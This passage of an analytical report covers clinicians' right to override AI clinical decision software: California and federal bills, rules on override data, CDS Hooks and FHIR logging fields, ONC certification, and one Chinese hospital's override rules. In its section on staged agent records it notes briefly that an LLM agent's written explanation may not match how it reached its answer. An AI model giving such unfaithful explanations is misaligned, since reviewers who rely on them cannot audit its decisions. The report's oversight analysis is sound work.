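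The bill might have had only a modest practical effect. Courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, and a manufacturer that relies on clinicians to catch errors can hardly argue that a missed error was unforeseeable. The bill also let defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the precautions they took, such as clear warnings about the software's limits, so a good lawyer could have used that evidence to make much of the same argument.

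Still, the bar would have complemented an existing rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Californian law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Together, the two rules would have stopped a manufacturer from escaping liability entirely by blaming the software's autonomy or the nurse's failure to override it, but because the bill was vetoed, a manufacturer can still try to blame the nurse.

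### Information that staff would have received

Earlier versions of AB 2575 would have given staff much more information about the software they used. An April draft would also have banned employers from using technology to "replace or limit" a worker's professional judgement (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Leaving this ban out of the final bill was wise, because even a hard stop on a dangerous dose might have counted as limiting judgement.

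California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) shows the June 18 draft alongside the wording it replaced. The older wording required hospitals to give staff written notice at least 90 days before a new system went into use, including notice that they could override it. The June draft instead let staff ask for a list of the systems in use and for basic facts about each one:

- its developer, intended users and intended patients
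- its known risks and the uses to avoid
- how it produces its outputs
- the data or research behind it, including known biases
- how well it performs and how the developer tested it

The version the governor vetoed contained none of this. Some descriptions of the bill are out of date, including GovBuddy's summary, which still mentions a notice to staff.

The loss matters because nurses need this information to judge when to disagree. If Beebe had known whether the sepsis model's developers had tested it on patients with leukaemia, she could have made a stronger case to the physician. Another law, SB 503, partly fills the gap. Holland & Knight report that from January 2027 it will require developers to give hospitals documentation on intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. Hospitals will therefore have much of the information that the June draft covered. The next step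 would be to require them to show it to the nurses and physicians who use the software.

### The veto and the arguments on each side

According to Holland & Knight's account of his veto message, Newsom vetoed AB 2575 because he thought the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them. This was the second veto of a Californian bill on these lines. The first, in September 2022, was of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022), on workers' rights, health information technology and clinical guidelines.

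Both objections have some force. Employers rarely act for a single reason, so a hospital that wanted to punish an override could usually cite another reason, such as late paperwork, and say that the override was not the sole cause. The test would then have protected very few people. The bill was meant to avoid the problem of expertise by not requiring the Commissioner to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care. But a hospital might dismiss a nurse for unsafe care after she lowers a vasopressor against the software's advice and the patient collapses. The override and the allegedly unsafe care would then be the same act. To decide why the hospital dismissed her, the Commissioner would need at least a rough idea of whether a competent nurse might have done the same.

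A revised bill could let the Commissioner ask a panel of clinicians whether the override was within the range of reasonable practice before deciding on the employer's motive. Texas already uses a similar panel, a committee of nurses, to judge disputes under its safe harbor procedure.

The nurses' union drew on bedside experience, including members' reports of pressure to follow alerts. California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) describes the bill as common-sense safeguards that would let clinicians exercise judgement without retaliation and make AI developers and hospitals answer for harm. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, the union's president, told *The Mercury News* that employers were bringing AI into work that nurses and physicians should do, and that employers would deny it.

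Hospitals opposed AB 2575 to the end. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says the bill would have prohibited a hospital from taking adverse action against a worker who overrode an output "even when a patient is harmed". This is partly fair, because harm to the patient would not by itself have removed the worker's protection. That rule was right, since a reasonable override can still turn out badly. But the description omits that workers would still have had to meet the standard of care. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse for a careless override if it could show that the carelessness was the reason for the discipline.

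SB 947, another new law, may give Californian staff some of the protection they lost. From July 2027, it will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee based solely on software output. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This could help a nurse whose manager relies on a score that ranks staff by how often they override the AI. It is less likely to help if the manager reads one chart and dislikes what the nurse did.

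### The Right to Override Act

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" an output. This definition fits a nurse who declines a sepsis protocol. It fits less well when a physician gives the recommended fluids but delays the vasopressor for an hour, as the clinicians who negotiated with the AI did in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues. Her decision is contrary to only part of the advice, and she may follow that part later.

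The federal bill defines clinical decision support more broadly than California's does. It includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, so it could cover the ordinary drug alerts that most research on overrides has studied. It also covers more workplaces, including school nurses' offices and health insurers. Physicians with admitting privileges, who may treat patients in a hospital without being its employees, would have the same rights as staff.

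Every employer that uses such software would have to adopt a policy that lets professionals override it promptly. The policy would have to allow an override that is appropriate for the patient "in the judgment of the health care professional" at the time, or necessary to comply with the law. This standard protects honest mistakes, so a nurse who holds a dose because she suspects bleeding would be within the policy even if a scan later showed none. She would still have to act within her scope of practice, so the bill would not let her choose a new heparin rate without an order or a protocol.

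Employers would also have to tell staff that the software is in use and that they may override it. Training would cover how and when to override, how developers built the system, and its possible biases. These requirements would restore much of what was removed from AB 2575.

Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union. The committee would advise on the policy, meet at least every three months and report problems and suggestions, which the employer would have to review. Nurses who kept seeing the same false alert would have a regular way to raise it with people who could have it changed. But the committee could not suspend a system or insist on a correction, and a meeting every three months would not help a nurse who notices four wrong heparin rates during a night shift.

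The penalties for retaliation are much stronger than in AB 2575. The ban covers dismissal, discipline and retaliatory investigations, and subtler measures such as a worse schedule, a poor performance review or a lost promotion. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. The Department of Health and Human Services would handle complaints about the override policy, and state attorneys general could sue over retaliation or the override policy.

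A worker could also sue directly in federal court. She could recover her losses, including back pay, or up to triple damages, and the court could reinstate her temporarily during the case. It could also award $5,000 to $20,000 for each time an employer punished an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 for each act of retaliation against someone who complained or helped with an investigation. Employers could not use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep such claims out of court. States that accept federal funds for a programme would lose their usual immunity from these suits, which would affect state university hospitals such as UC Davis.

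The bill bans punishment "because" of an override, which also avoids the "solely" test that Newsom criticised. For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The worker need only show that the protected act contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. If a hospital dismissed a nurse a week after an override and cited late paperwork, it would have to show that it dismisses other nurses for late paperwork too.

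The protection covers professionals who override an output but not those who rely on one that turns out to be wrong. It also expressly does not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. That exception is reasonable, since patients should not lose their right to compensation because of a rule about employment. But a nurse might wrongly assume that a "right to override" protects her from a patient's lawsuit as well as from her employer.

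The federal bill went to committee when it was introduced. It will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. It would not displace state law or union contracts, so either could go further. Illinois has its own bill, HB 4804, and the 2026 New York nurses' contract includes a clause on AI. A contract binds only the employers that signed it, but a union can usually enforce it through a grievance without waiting for a government agency.

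### Should override data be confidential?

The Right to Override Act would also restrict what employers do with override data, meaning any data about whether staff followed an output or departed from it, including audit logs. An employer's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a specific professional, or about a group small enough that others could reasonably work out who was in it.

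There are two exceptions. An employer may share the data when informing a patient or the patient's representative about a decision in the patient's care. It may also share the data in a civil, criminal or administrative action that involves malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. Separately, the bill states that it does not prevent employers from reviewing how well the software performs.

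The case for confidentiality is that staff will not be honest in a record they expect managers to use against them. Many nurses in the Black Book poll said their employers already used AI-derived data to review or coach them. A nurse who knows that her manager receives a monthly list of overrides can easily look better by accepting more outputs, including wrong ones, or by giving bland reasons that nobody will question. Either would make the record less useful for finding faults in the software.

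The ban on retaliation does not remove this fear. Proving a motive takes time and money, and a manager may think less of a nurse without doing anything she could challenge. A manager who never sees her individual figures cannot hold them against her.

The case against is that some overrides are dangerous, and finding them often requires knowing who made them. In the LOGIC-2 trial of insulin software, the researchers thought few of the major overrides were justified. A hospital with similar results would want to find out which nurses needed help and what had worried them. Averages can hide the problem. Suppose 20 nurses each receive 50 heparin recommendations a month. Nineteen of them override two each, and the twentieth overrides 30. The ward's rate is 68 in 1,000, or 6.8%, which would not raise concern. The twentieth nurse may distrust computers, or she may look after the patients whom the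 software handles worst. To find out which, someone must be able to see that the 30 overrides are hers and discuss them with a clinical reviewer.

The rule on small groups makes this harder. If a hospital has only two pharmacists on nights, a figure for night-time overrides nearly identifies them. The hospital might have to merge it with the daytime figure, and a fault that appears only at night, such as a delayed feed of laboratory results, could go unnoticed in the combined figure.

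The bill does not define "sharing," and much depends on what the word means. If it means disclosure outside the hospital, internal review can continue almost as before, but a manager can still see each nurse's figures, so the rule does little to reassure staff. If it includes passing data from one employee to another, the rule could interfere with treatment. A physician's reason for overriding a drug alert is data about a specific professional, and the pharmacist needs to read it before releasing the drug. At the end of a shift, a nurse has to tell the next nurse that she kept the old heparin rate and why. Neither exception clearly covers these exchanges. The bill's sponsors almost certainly did not mean to ban them, and federal regulations could make that clear, but the bill itself should do so.

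On the stricter reading, a hospital could not show a senior clinician a worrying pattern of overrides in time to prevent harm, but the exception for legal action would let it hand over the same data once an injured patient had sued. The nurse would therefore lose her confidentiality in the cases where she had most to fear from the record.

As drafted, the limit would probably protect honest overriding in some hospitals and hinder audit in others, depending on how their lawyers interpret one word. Restricting who may use the data, and for what, would better serve both protection and audit. Colleagues treating the patient would see the override and the reason. A clinical reviewer with no say over pay, schedules or promotion could see names and talk to the people concerned. Managers would get totals, and would learn a nurse's name only if the reviewer found serious or repeated unsafe practice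 and the nurse had already had a chance to respond. The hospital would also log each time someone opened the named data, so that a nurse who suspected retaliation could find out whether her manager had looked.

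## Recording an override in standard data fields

Rules on who may see override data are of little use unless the data show what the clinician did. That is hard to record when different companies supply the patient record system and the advice, because the two products need a common format for the clinician's response. HL7 International, which publishes formats for exchanging health data, has a standard for this called Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Hooks.

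### From hook to card

A hook is a point in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order, at which the record system requests advice from other software. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, now at version 2.0.1 and still a standard for trial use, defines this exchange. Suppose the heparin software uses the standard, and the physician on call opens the man's chart at 2 a.m. The record system sends the heparin service a request that carries a unique identifier and, normally, identifiers for the physician and the patient. The record system can attach data that the service specified in advance, such as the man's weight and latest clotting test, or give the service temporary access to look them up. The service should reply in about half a second.

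The reply is a list of cards. A card may simply give information, or it may contain suggestions that the clinician can accept on screen. Here it contains one suggestion, to raise the heparin from 1,400 to 1,550 units an hour. The physician has just found new bruises on the man's arms, so she declines. The record system then sends the service a feedback message like this invented one:

```
{
  "feedback": [
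    {
      "card": "7c1e4a52-9b0d-4f36-8a21-5d3e60c7b914",
      "outcome": "overridden",
      "overrideReason": {
        "reason": {
          "system": "urn:example:heparin-reasons",
          "code": "bleeding",
          "display": "Signs of bleeding"
        },
        "userComment": "New bruises on both arms. Repeat clotting test first."
      },
      "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-10-07T06:12:00Z"
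    }
  ]
}
```

HL7 defines each field in its working draft of version 3.0.0, which may still change.

| Field | When it must appear | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| card | Always | The identifier that the service gave the card |
| outcome | Always | "Accepted" or "overridden", and nothing else |
| acceptedSuggestions | If the outcome is "accepted" | The identifier of each suggestion the clinician accepted |
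| overrideReason: reason | If the clinician picked a reason from the card's list | The code for that reason |
| overrideReason: userComment | If there is an override reason but no code | The clinician's own words |
| outcomeTimestamp | Always | When the clinician acted on the card, in Coordinated Universal Time |

The service supplies the list of reasons with the card, so whoever designs the heparin software also decides which objections a physician can express with a code. The time in the example, 06:12, is 2:12 a.m. in New York. A reviewer comparing the message with a pump log in local time must convert one of the times, or the physician will seem to have refused the increase four hours later than she did.

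### What the standard can count as acceptance

A record system can report a card as accepted only if it also identifies a suggestion that the clinician accepted. A card that only gives information has no suggestions, so it can't be reported as accepted. Suppose a card warns that the man's weight looks wrong, and the physician has him reweighed and corrects the entry. She acted on the warning, but the record system can report only "overridden" or send nothing. If a hospital calculated an override rate for such cards from the feedback messages, the rate would be 100% however useful the warnings were.

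For cards with several suggestions, the format records more than a simple accept-or-override log. A sepsis card could suggest a blood test, fluids and antibiotics separately. If a clinician accepted only the first two, the message would list those, and a reviewer could infer that she hadn't accepted the antibiotics. This captures some of the negotiation that Sivaraman and colleagues saw in intensive care, if the service splits its advice into parts. Her reason for not accepting the antibiotics is harder to record. HL7's draft doesn't forbid an override reason on an accepted card, but it defines that field as the reason the user overrode the card, so a service may not check for one there.

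The standard fields have no separate outcome for a changed dose. If the physician raised the heparin to 1,450 units instead of the recommended 1,550, the record system would still have to report "accepted" or "overridden". It could add the actual dose in an extension, a field HL7 provides for extra data. But the service would have to be programmed in advance to interpret the extension, and another supplier's service probably wouldn't be.

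### Dismissed cards and untouched cards

A clinician can dismiss a card without giving a reason. The record system then reports "overridden" and leaves out the override reason, which HL7 makes optional. If nobody touches the card, there is no action to report and no outcome that fits, so several quite different events all leave the service with no feedback.

| What happened | What the service can tell |
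|---|---|
| The service had no advice to give | It returned an empty list of cards |
| The service could not get data it needed | It returned an error instead of a card |
| The record system did not display the card | Nothing |
| The clinician saw the card and left it alone | Nothing |
| The clinician dismissed the card without a reason | "Overridden" |
| The clinician dismissed the card with a reason | "Overridden", with the reason |

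The third row is possible because the standard allows a record system to display the cards it receives but doesn't require it to. The service has a count of the cards it returned, so its supplier can subtract those with feedback to find how many had none. The supplier can't tell how many of those a clinician saw.

Suppose the heparin service returns 100 cards in a week. Clinicians accept 20, override 30 with a reason, dismiss 10 without one and leave 40 untouched. If dismissals count as overrides, the override rate is 67% of the cards that got a response and 40% of all cards. If untouched cards count too, it is 80% of all cards. A supplier could use the same week's data to defend the software by quoting 40% that a union could use to argue for its removal by quoting 80%.

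The three groups also need different remedies. A written reason may point to a fault in the advice, as the bruises do. Dismissals without a reason may mean that the list lacks the right option or that staff are too busy to choose one. Even a recorded reason can be inaccurate, as with the allergy alerts in Alabama. An untouched card may have gone to the wrong person or opened behind another window. To find out, the hospital needs its own record of when each card appeared on screen and to whom. The TREWS logs similarly separated the sepsis alerts that clinicians never evaluated from the rest.

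### What the message leaves out

The feedback message does not identify the physician. Like the EU's minimum for clinical logs, it could meet the standard without showing who rejected the advice. It also has no field for:

- her role
- the rule or protocol that allowed her to decline
- the version of the model that produced the rate
- the patient data behind it
- what happened to the heparin afterwards

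The original request can fill some of these gaps. It normally identifies the user, and the service can look up that person's professional role in the record system. It may also include the weight and test result used in the calculation. But the service has to keep the request and match it to the card. Even then, the person who triggered the request may not be the one who answered the card. If a resident opens the chart but the senior physician refuses the card's suggestion, a reviewer would attribute the refusal to the resident.

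A professional role is also limited evidence of authority to override. "Registered nurse" doesn't show whether a heparin protocol covered the patient or whether the nurse had called the physician. After a dispute like the one at UC Davis, a reviewer would want to know which rule the nurse relied on, but neither the request nor the feedback has a standard field for it.

The message goes to the service, which an outside company may run, so the hospital needs its own copy. The physician's comment about the bruises may leave the hospital with the message, and the confidentiality rules in the proposed Right to Override Act might restrict that if the data identified her.

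### Filling the gaps with AuditEvent and Provenance

HL7 also publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a set of standard forms for health data. Each form, called a resource, describes one kind of thing, such as a patient, a test result or a drug order. Two resources are useful for recording overrides. AuditEvent is a log entry for an event, such as a user opening a chart or changing an order. Provenance describes how a piece of data came to exist, including who was responsible for it and what they based it on.

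In FHIR's fourth release, on which the published version of CDS Hooks is based, the two could hold most of what the feedback message lacks:

| Missing item | Where it can go | Entry for the refused increase |
|---|---|---|
| Person and role | The list of agents, in either resource | The physician on call |
| Authority relied on | The policy field, in either resource | Hospital rule that a prescriber may decline a recommended rate |
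| Model version | A separate record for the software, which either resource can list as an agent | Heparin software, version 4.2 |
| Data used | The list of entities, in either resource | Clotting result from 1:40 a.m. and weight on admission |
| Final action | The drug order itself, which either resource can point to | Heparin left at 1,400 units an hour |

Refusals fit AuditEvent better than Provenance. A Provenance record must point to at least one piece of data, and it usually explains something that a person or system has created or changed. When the physician declines the increase, the old order stays in force. The hospital could attach a Provenance record to that order or to a short note about the refusal, but software that creates these records only when an order changes wouldn't create one. AuditEvent can record the refusal whether or not any data changes. If the physician lowered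 the rate instead, a Provenance record on the new order would be the natural place to explain why.

The hospital also has to include the card's identifier in the AuditEvent so that a reviewer can move between the log and the feedback message. Otherwise the reviewer has to match them by time, which is unreliable on a night when one physician answers cards for four patients. References to test results should point to the version that existed at 2 a.m. Laboratories sometimes correct results, and a physician who acted sensibly on the original figure could look careless if the reviewer sees only the corrected one.

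Both resources require a time and at least one agent, but the fields for the policy and the data used are optional. A record system can therefore produce a valid AuditEvent that shows who refused the dose but not under what authority or on what evidence. A hospital that wants those details has to specify them when it buys or configures the software.

### What US certification requires

American rules require some of this recording, mostly for the older kind of software. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets criteria for certifying health record products. Certification is voluntary for developers, but healthcare providers need certified products to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements,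 Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) quotes the criterion for decision support, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which requires a product to let users provide electronic feedback on "evidence-based" interventions. The regulation as written in 2024 also requires that selected users be able to export the feedback in a form computers can process. The export must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback the user gave, the user, the date and the location. The required fields include the user and location, which the CDS Hooks message omits, but not the user's authority or the model version.

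The feedback requirement applies to evidence-based interventions, which Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as those that selected users can switch on and that draw on data such as diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results and vital signs. It does not cover predictive interventions, which rely on models that derive patterns from training data. According to ONC (2024), an evidence-based intervention is also exempt if it uses none of the data elements on the agency's list.

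The feedback requirement would normally cover a sepsis score with fixed points for fever and pulse, but not a machine-learning model that gives the same warning. Anyone reviewing overrides of AI needs feedback on the model more. An expert can read a fixed rule and see why it misfired on a patient with leukaemia, but a model's errors are much harder to find without a record of when clinicians disagreed with it.

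In October 2026, ONC published a final rule known as HTI-5, which takes effect on December 28. It is a deregulatory measure, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says its aim is to reduce the burden on developers. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but in the end removed 14. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* sets out what happened to decision support:

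| Requirement | Under the final rule |
|---|---|
| Feedback on evidence-based interventions | Kept, and renumbered (b)(11)(ii)(B) |
| Support for "source attributes", the background facts about each intervention | Removed |
| Users' ability to see and modify source attributes | Removed |
| Risk management for predictive interventions | Removed |
| Range of data covered for predictive interventions | Narrowed |
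| Privacy and security criteria | Kept |

The last row matters for overrides because its criteria include audit reports and tamper-resistant logs, as listed in Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*. A certified product must therefore still log users' actions on health information, even when the advice came from a predictive model. A log entry showing that a physician opened the chart at 2:10 and left the order unchanged could help a reviewer, but it wouldn't show that she had refused advice.

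The loss of source attributes makes the model harder to identify. The attributes include the developer, release and revision dates, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A hospital investigating the refused increase could have used the revision date to work out which version was running that night. From December, it will have to get this information from the supplier under a contract or, in California, from the documentation that SB 503 will require. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that removing standard disclosures leaves them to vet AI themselves. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new transparency requirements.

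Developers may keep features that certification no longer requires, and many probably will for existing customers. A hospital negotiating a contract now could ask that the feedback function also cover predictive tools and that every card include the model version. Both are easy to add while the supplier is building the connection. Without them, the hospital would find it very hard to reconstruct this information after a patient has had a bleed.

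### Records of each stage of an AI agent's decision

A single card is a poor record of an AI agent that works through several steps before it recommends anything. One design for such agents stores the evidence and the probability of each option at every stage, so a reviewer can see where the decision went wrong. An invented record for the heparin increase might look like this:

| Question | Evidence stored | Probabilities |
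|---|---|---|
| Is the clotting result reliable? | Latest result, previous result, time of sample | Yes 90%, no 10% |
| Is the patient free of bleeding? | Blood count, nursing notes up to midnight | Yes 95%, no 5% |
| If so, which rate is best? | Weight, current rate, latest clotting result | Raise 97%, keep 3% |

When the physician declines because of the bruises, the reviewer can see that she disagreed with the agent's judgment about bleeding, which was based on two-hour-old notes. She may have agreed with its dosing. The fix would be to give the agent newer information, and changing the dosing model could make the model worse. In the earlier example, where the laboratory changed its clotting test at midnight, all four patients' records would show the same doubtful test result at the first stage. That might reveal a shared fault sooner than four separate overrides would.

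The stages also show where confidence is overstated. The agent's 97% confidence in the increase assumes that its first two answers are right. If those answers are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, and the chance that all three are right is about 83%. A card that showed only the 97% would make the physician's refusal look much bolder than it was.

Probabilities are useful in such a record only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time. A hospital could test this by having clinicians judge a few hundred stored answers against the charts without seeing the agent's probabilities. If only 140 of 200 answers marked 90% were right (70%), the hospital should not use the stored probabilities to decide whose override was reasonable.

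Even a calibrated record covers only what the agent looked at. The bruises are missing from the table because nobody had entered them. If the agent is built on a language model, its written explanation may also differ from the process that produced the answer, so a reviewer should give more weight to the stored data. Because the extra detail takes time to read, it makes sense to read the full record only for selected cases, starting with refusals of advice that the agent rated as nearly certain, since the clinician either knew something important or made a serious mistake.

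### Training models on recorded overrides

Feedback messages can also serve as training data. HL7 describes feedback as how a service receives the outcomes of its recommendations. A supplier that receives thousands of refusals has reason to use them to improve its model, but the model may also learn to repeat clinicians' mistakes.

When the software is usually right, most overrides can be mistaken even if the clinicians are good. Suppose the heparin software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Clinicians override 40 of the 50, but they also override a tenth of the 950 correct ones. Of the 135 overrides, 95 (70%) are mistaken. A supplier that treated every override as a correction would train the model on more mistakes than corrections. It would also count the ten missed errors as correct recommendations.

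The problem could be worse in practice, because about 90% of the major overrides in the LOGIC-2 insulin trial would have been incorrect training examples by the researchers' criteria. A model trained on the cautious overrides in the insulin studies would come to recommend lower doses and leave more patients with high glucose.

Worse, the hospital might mistake this for an improvement. Once the model had learned the nurses' caution, they would override it less often, even though patients' glucose control had deteriorated. A falling override rate after retraining therefore shows that the software's recommendations match its users' decisions more closely, which is an improvement only if those decisions were right.

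Singh and colleagues' unvalidated proposal for sorting and weighting overrides needs information that the standard feedback message mostly lacks, including the clinician's skill and whether she had the same information as the software. A service could improve on this by basing its list of reasons on the causes of overrides, with options such as "I have information the software lacks", "I disagree on the same information" and "I agree but can't do this now". The physician who found the bruises would choose the first. Her override would then be a reason to give the software better information about bleeding, and the supplier could leave the software's dosing unchanged.

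Training only on overrides that independent reviewers have checked is slower but safer. At ten minutes a chart, reviewing the 135 overrides in the example would take about 22 hours, which is reasonable for a drug as dangerous as heparin. The reviewers should also read a sample of accepted recommendations, or the ten wrong ones will stay in the training data as successes. Patients' outcomes can help but can't replace this review, because clinicians may override most often for the sickest patients, who do worse regardless of the decision.

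The hospital should also control when a retrained model replaces the old one. It could keep a set of reviewed cases out of the training data and run both versions on them before the switch. If the new version recommended too little heparin in cases that the old one handled correctly, the hospital could refuse the update. From the day of the switch, each override record would need the new version number, since clinicians may have refused advice in September that the October model would never give.

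## One hospital's written override rules, tested on a worked example

Standard data fields can store an override, but each hospital has to decide who may make one. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the Guangming branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital, in southern China, as part of a study of a 26-bed ward for soft tissue injuries. As written, the rules work well when a physician is available, but an invented night-time case shows that a nurse could have nobody to ask and no clear right to wait.

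### The ward and its rules

The ward is "caregiver-free", meaning trained healthcare assistants replace the relatives who often look after patients in Chinese hospitals. In March 2025 the hospital installed DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, on its own computers, and the full system went live on the ward on April 1. Wristbands and monitors send patients' vital signs to the hospital's records, sensors detect falls, and software reminds nurses to take measurements or turn patients. AI also suggests herbal formulas, acupuncture points and a syndrome differentiation, the step in traditional Chinese medicine where a practitioner sorts symptoms into a pattern that guides treatment.

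A licensed physician may override any of these outputs. A nurse may reject a suggested task, such as a reminder to measure blood pressure, but must consult a physician before overriding a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override automatically.

Syndrome differentiation has the strictest procedure. The software first compares the model's answer with the patient's recorded symptoms and test results, and raises a high-risk alert if they conflict. A physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty then reads the answer alongside the original data and accepts, modifies or rejects it. A simple accept-or-override log has no "modified" option. The patient's record always uses the version the physician approved. The physician must record a reason for modifying the answer, but the published rules do not require one for rejecting it entirely, even though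 rejection is the stronger disagreement.

The rules also allocate liability. The hospital's AI centre and its contractor are liable for harm from a proven design flaw, insufficient training data or a known error they failed to correct. A clinician who overrides a correct recommendation or skips the required checks is liable for any resulting harm. Hospital managers, the developer and independent experts review the case and divide the liability if the AI and the clinician were both wrong by the prevailing standard of care. The hospital's ethics committee approved this scheme, and staff include it in the patient consent process.

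This arrangement gives a cautious physician who is unsure a reason to accept the software's recommendation. If she overrides a recommendation that turns out to be correct, she bears the liability, even if the override was reasonable on the information she had. If she accepts a wrong recommendation after checking it properly, the review may assign part of the liability to the developer. It would be fairer to judge an override by what the physician knew at the time, as the proposed Right to Override Act would do for discipline by employers.

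### What the ward measured

Peng and colleagues compared 108 patients from January to March 2025 with 108 from April to June. Nurses' time on documentation fell from 47.3 to 18.6 minutes per patient per day, and their time on vital signs fell from 24.6 to 3.8 minutes. The median response time to an alert fell from 8.4 to 2.1 minutes.

None of this shows whether the override rules work. The study doesn't report how many overrides occurred, how often nurses consulted physicians, or whether the overrides were right. Its planned outcomes included medication errors, pressure injuries and early detection of deterioration, but it reports no results for them. The table headed "Clinical quality outcomes" covers only walking distance, the two time measures and the response to alerts. A faster response to an alert is not necessarily better, since dismissing an alert takes less time than investigating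 it.

Even the time savings are uncertain. The study had no comparison ward. The hospital installed sensors in February and connected the AI in March, so the "before" period already included parts of the new system. The researchers also fitted trends to only three monthly figures on each side of the launch, which is too few to separate the system's effect from changes already under way.

Peng and colleagues calculate that the ward saved 21.45 nursing hours a day, equivalent to 2.68 full-time nurses, and suggest that faster alerts let one nurse safely monitor more patients. They report no safety results to support that. If a hospital used the savings to cut its night staff, a nurse who doubted an output would have fewer colleagues to ask about overriding it.

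The hospital sensibly does not yet use the system for emergency or intensive care. However, the published rules do not cover what happens to the AI's advice when a patient on an ordinary ward becomes an emergency.

### Insulin at 3 a.m.

Peng and colleagues describe no insulin-dosing software on the ward, so this case applies their rules to a different kind of tool. A 66-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes receives liquid food continuously through a tube in her nose, and insulin through a drip at 3 units an hour. At 2:50 a.m. she pulls the tube out in her sleep. Nobody has told the software that the feed has stopped. Her last two glucose readings were 196 and 214 mg/dL, and at 3 a.m. the software recommends raising the insulin to 4 units an hour. The nurse finds the tube on the pillow and calls the physician on duty, who is treating an emergency on another floor and does not answer.

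The recommendation is reasonable given the data the software has. According to NEJM Clinician, the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards for hospitals call for starting or intensifying treatment when glucose reaches 180 mg/dL at least twice within 24 hours. A reviewer who saw only the glucose readings might conclude that the software was right and the nurse was wrong.

Interrupted feeds are common enough for a hospital to plan for them. *Interruption of enteral nutrition in the intensive care unit* counted 567 interruptions among 100 patients in one unit in 2013, with a median length of 5.5 hours. The reviewers could not determine the reason for 29% of them. Software that relies on someone entering a reason for each interruption would probably miss many.

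The danger is hypoglycaemia, which can occur when a patient has insulin but no longer has the food to match it. *A Pilot Study on the Evaluation of an Inpatient Glycaemic Management Protocol* identifies this mismatch as a cause, and notes that in Singapore physicians set the timing of medicines while dietitians schedule the feeds. In *Simulation and qualitative analysis of glucose variability, mean glucose, and hypoglycemia*, researchers stopped nutrition for eight simulated patients receiving insulin under the skin. Glucose fell to about 60 mg/dL in four of them when a dose of rapid-acting insulin exceeded 4 units.

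Suppose the nurse repeats the test at 3:02 and gets 205 mg/dL. If the woman's glucose then fell by 60 mg/dL an hour on her current dose, it would reach 70, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia, in two and a quarter hours. If it fell by 80 an hour on the higher dose, it would get there in about an hour and 40 minutes. Refusing the increase would therefore delay hypoglycaemia by only about half an hour. The more urgent problem is the 3 units an hour already running, which a physician ordered when she was still being fed.

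The Guangming rules require the nurse to consult a physician before overriding the recommendation. As at UC Davis, it is unclear whether "consult" means telling the physician or getting the physician's agreement. It is also unclear whether leaving the increase unaccepted for ten minutes counts as overriding it. If it does, the nurse breaks the rules by waiting for the required call.

The rules set no time limit for the physician to answer a nurse, and they name nobody else to call if the physician doesn't respond. Yet the same ward promises patients that a caregiver will respond within ten seconds when they press the call button.

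The nurse's liability is uncertain too. The rules give the power to override to clinicians, defined as licensed physicians, and then make "a clinician" liable for overriding a correct recommendation. By that definition the clause doesn't cover her, but she could hardly rely on this at 3 a.m. Because the system logs overrides, it might record nothing if she waited, not even her unanswered calls.

Published advice to nurses would not resolve this. In their framework, Alqaisi and colleagues advise nurses to override AI when clinical signs contradict it. This advice is part of the component that their reviewers rated most relevant, with 29 of 31 in favour. A nurse at Guangming who followed it on a treatment without reaching a physician would break her hospital's rules.

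### A pause, a time limit and a named deputy

A nurse in this position needs only the power to stop the insulin safely while she finds someone who can choose a new dose. A hospital could give her that power in a standing protocol for interrupted feeds. Under the protocol, she would not accept the software's proposed increase. She would stop the insulin drip, start a sugar drip that physicians had approved in advance, and test the patient's glucose every 30 minutes. For patients with type 1 diabetes, the protocol would specify a low insulin rate instead of a full stop.

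This has precedents. *Effectiveness of a Nurse-Managed Protocol to Prevent Hypoglycemia in Hospitalized Patients* describes a hospital department that frequently saw hypoglycaemia when patients ate only part of a meal or fasted. The department introduced a protocol under which nurses made sure that patients with diabetes got the recommended carbohydrate, or reduced their mealtime insulin to match. In her summary for *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, Andjela Drincic of the University of Nebraska Medical Center also recommends having orders ready in case a tube feed stops or its rate changes.

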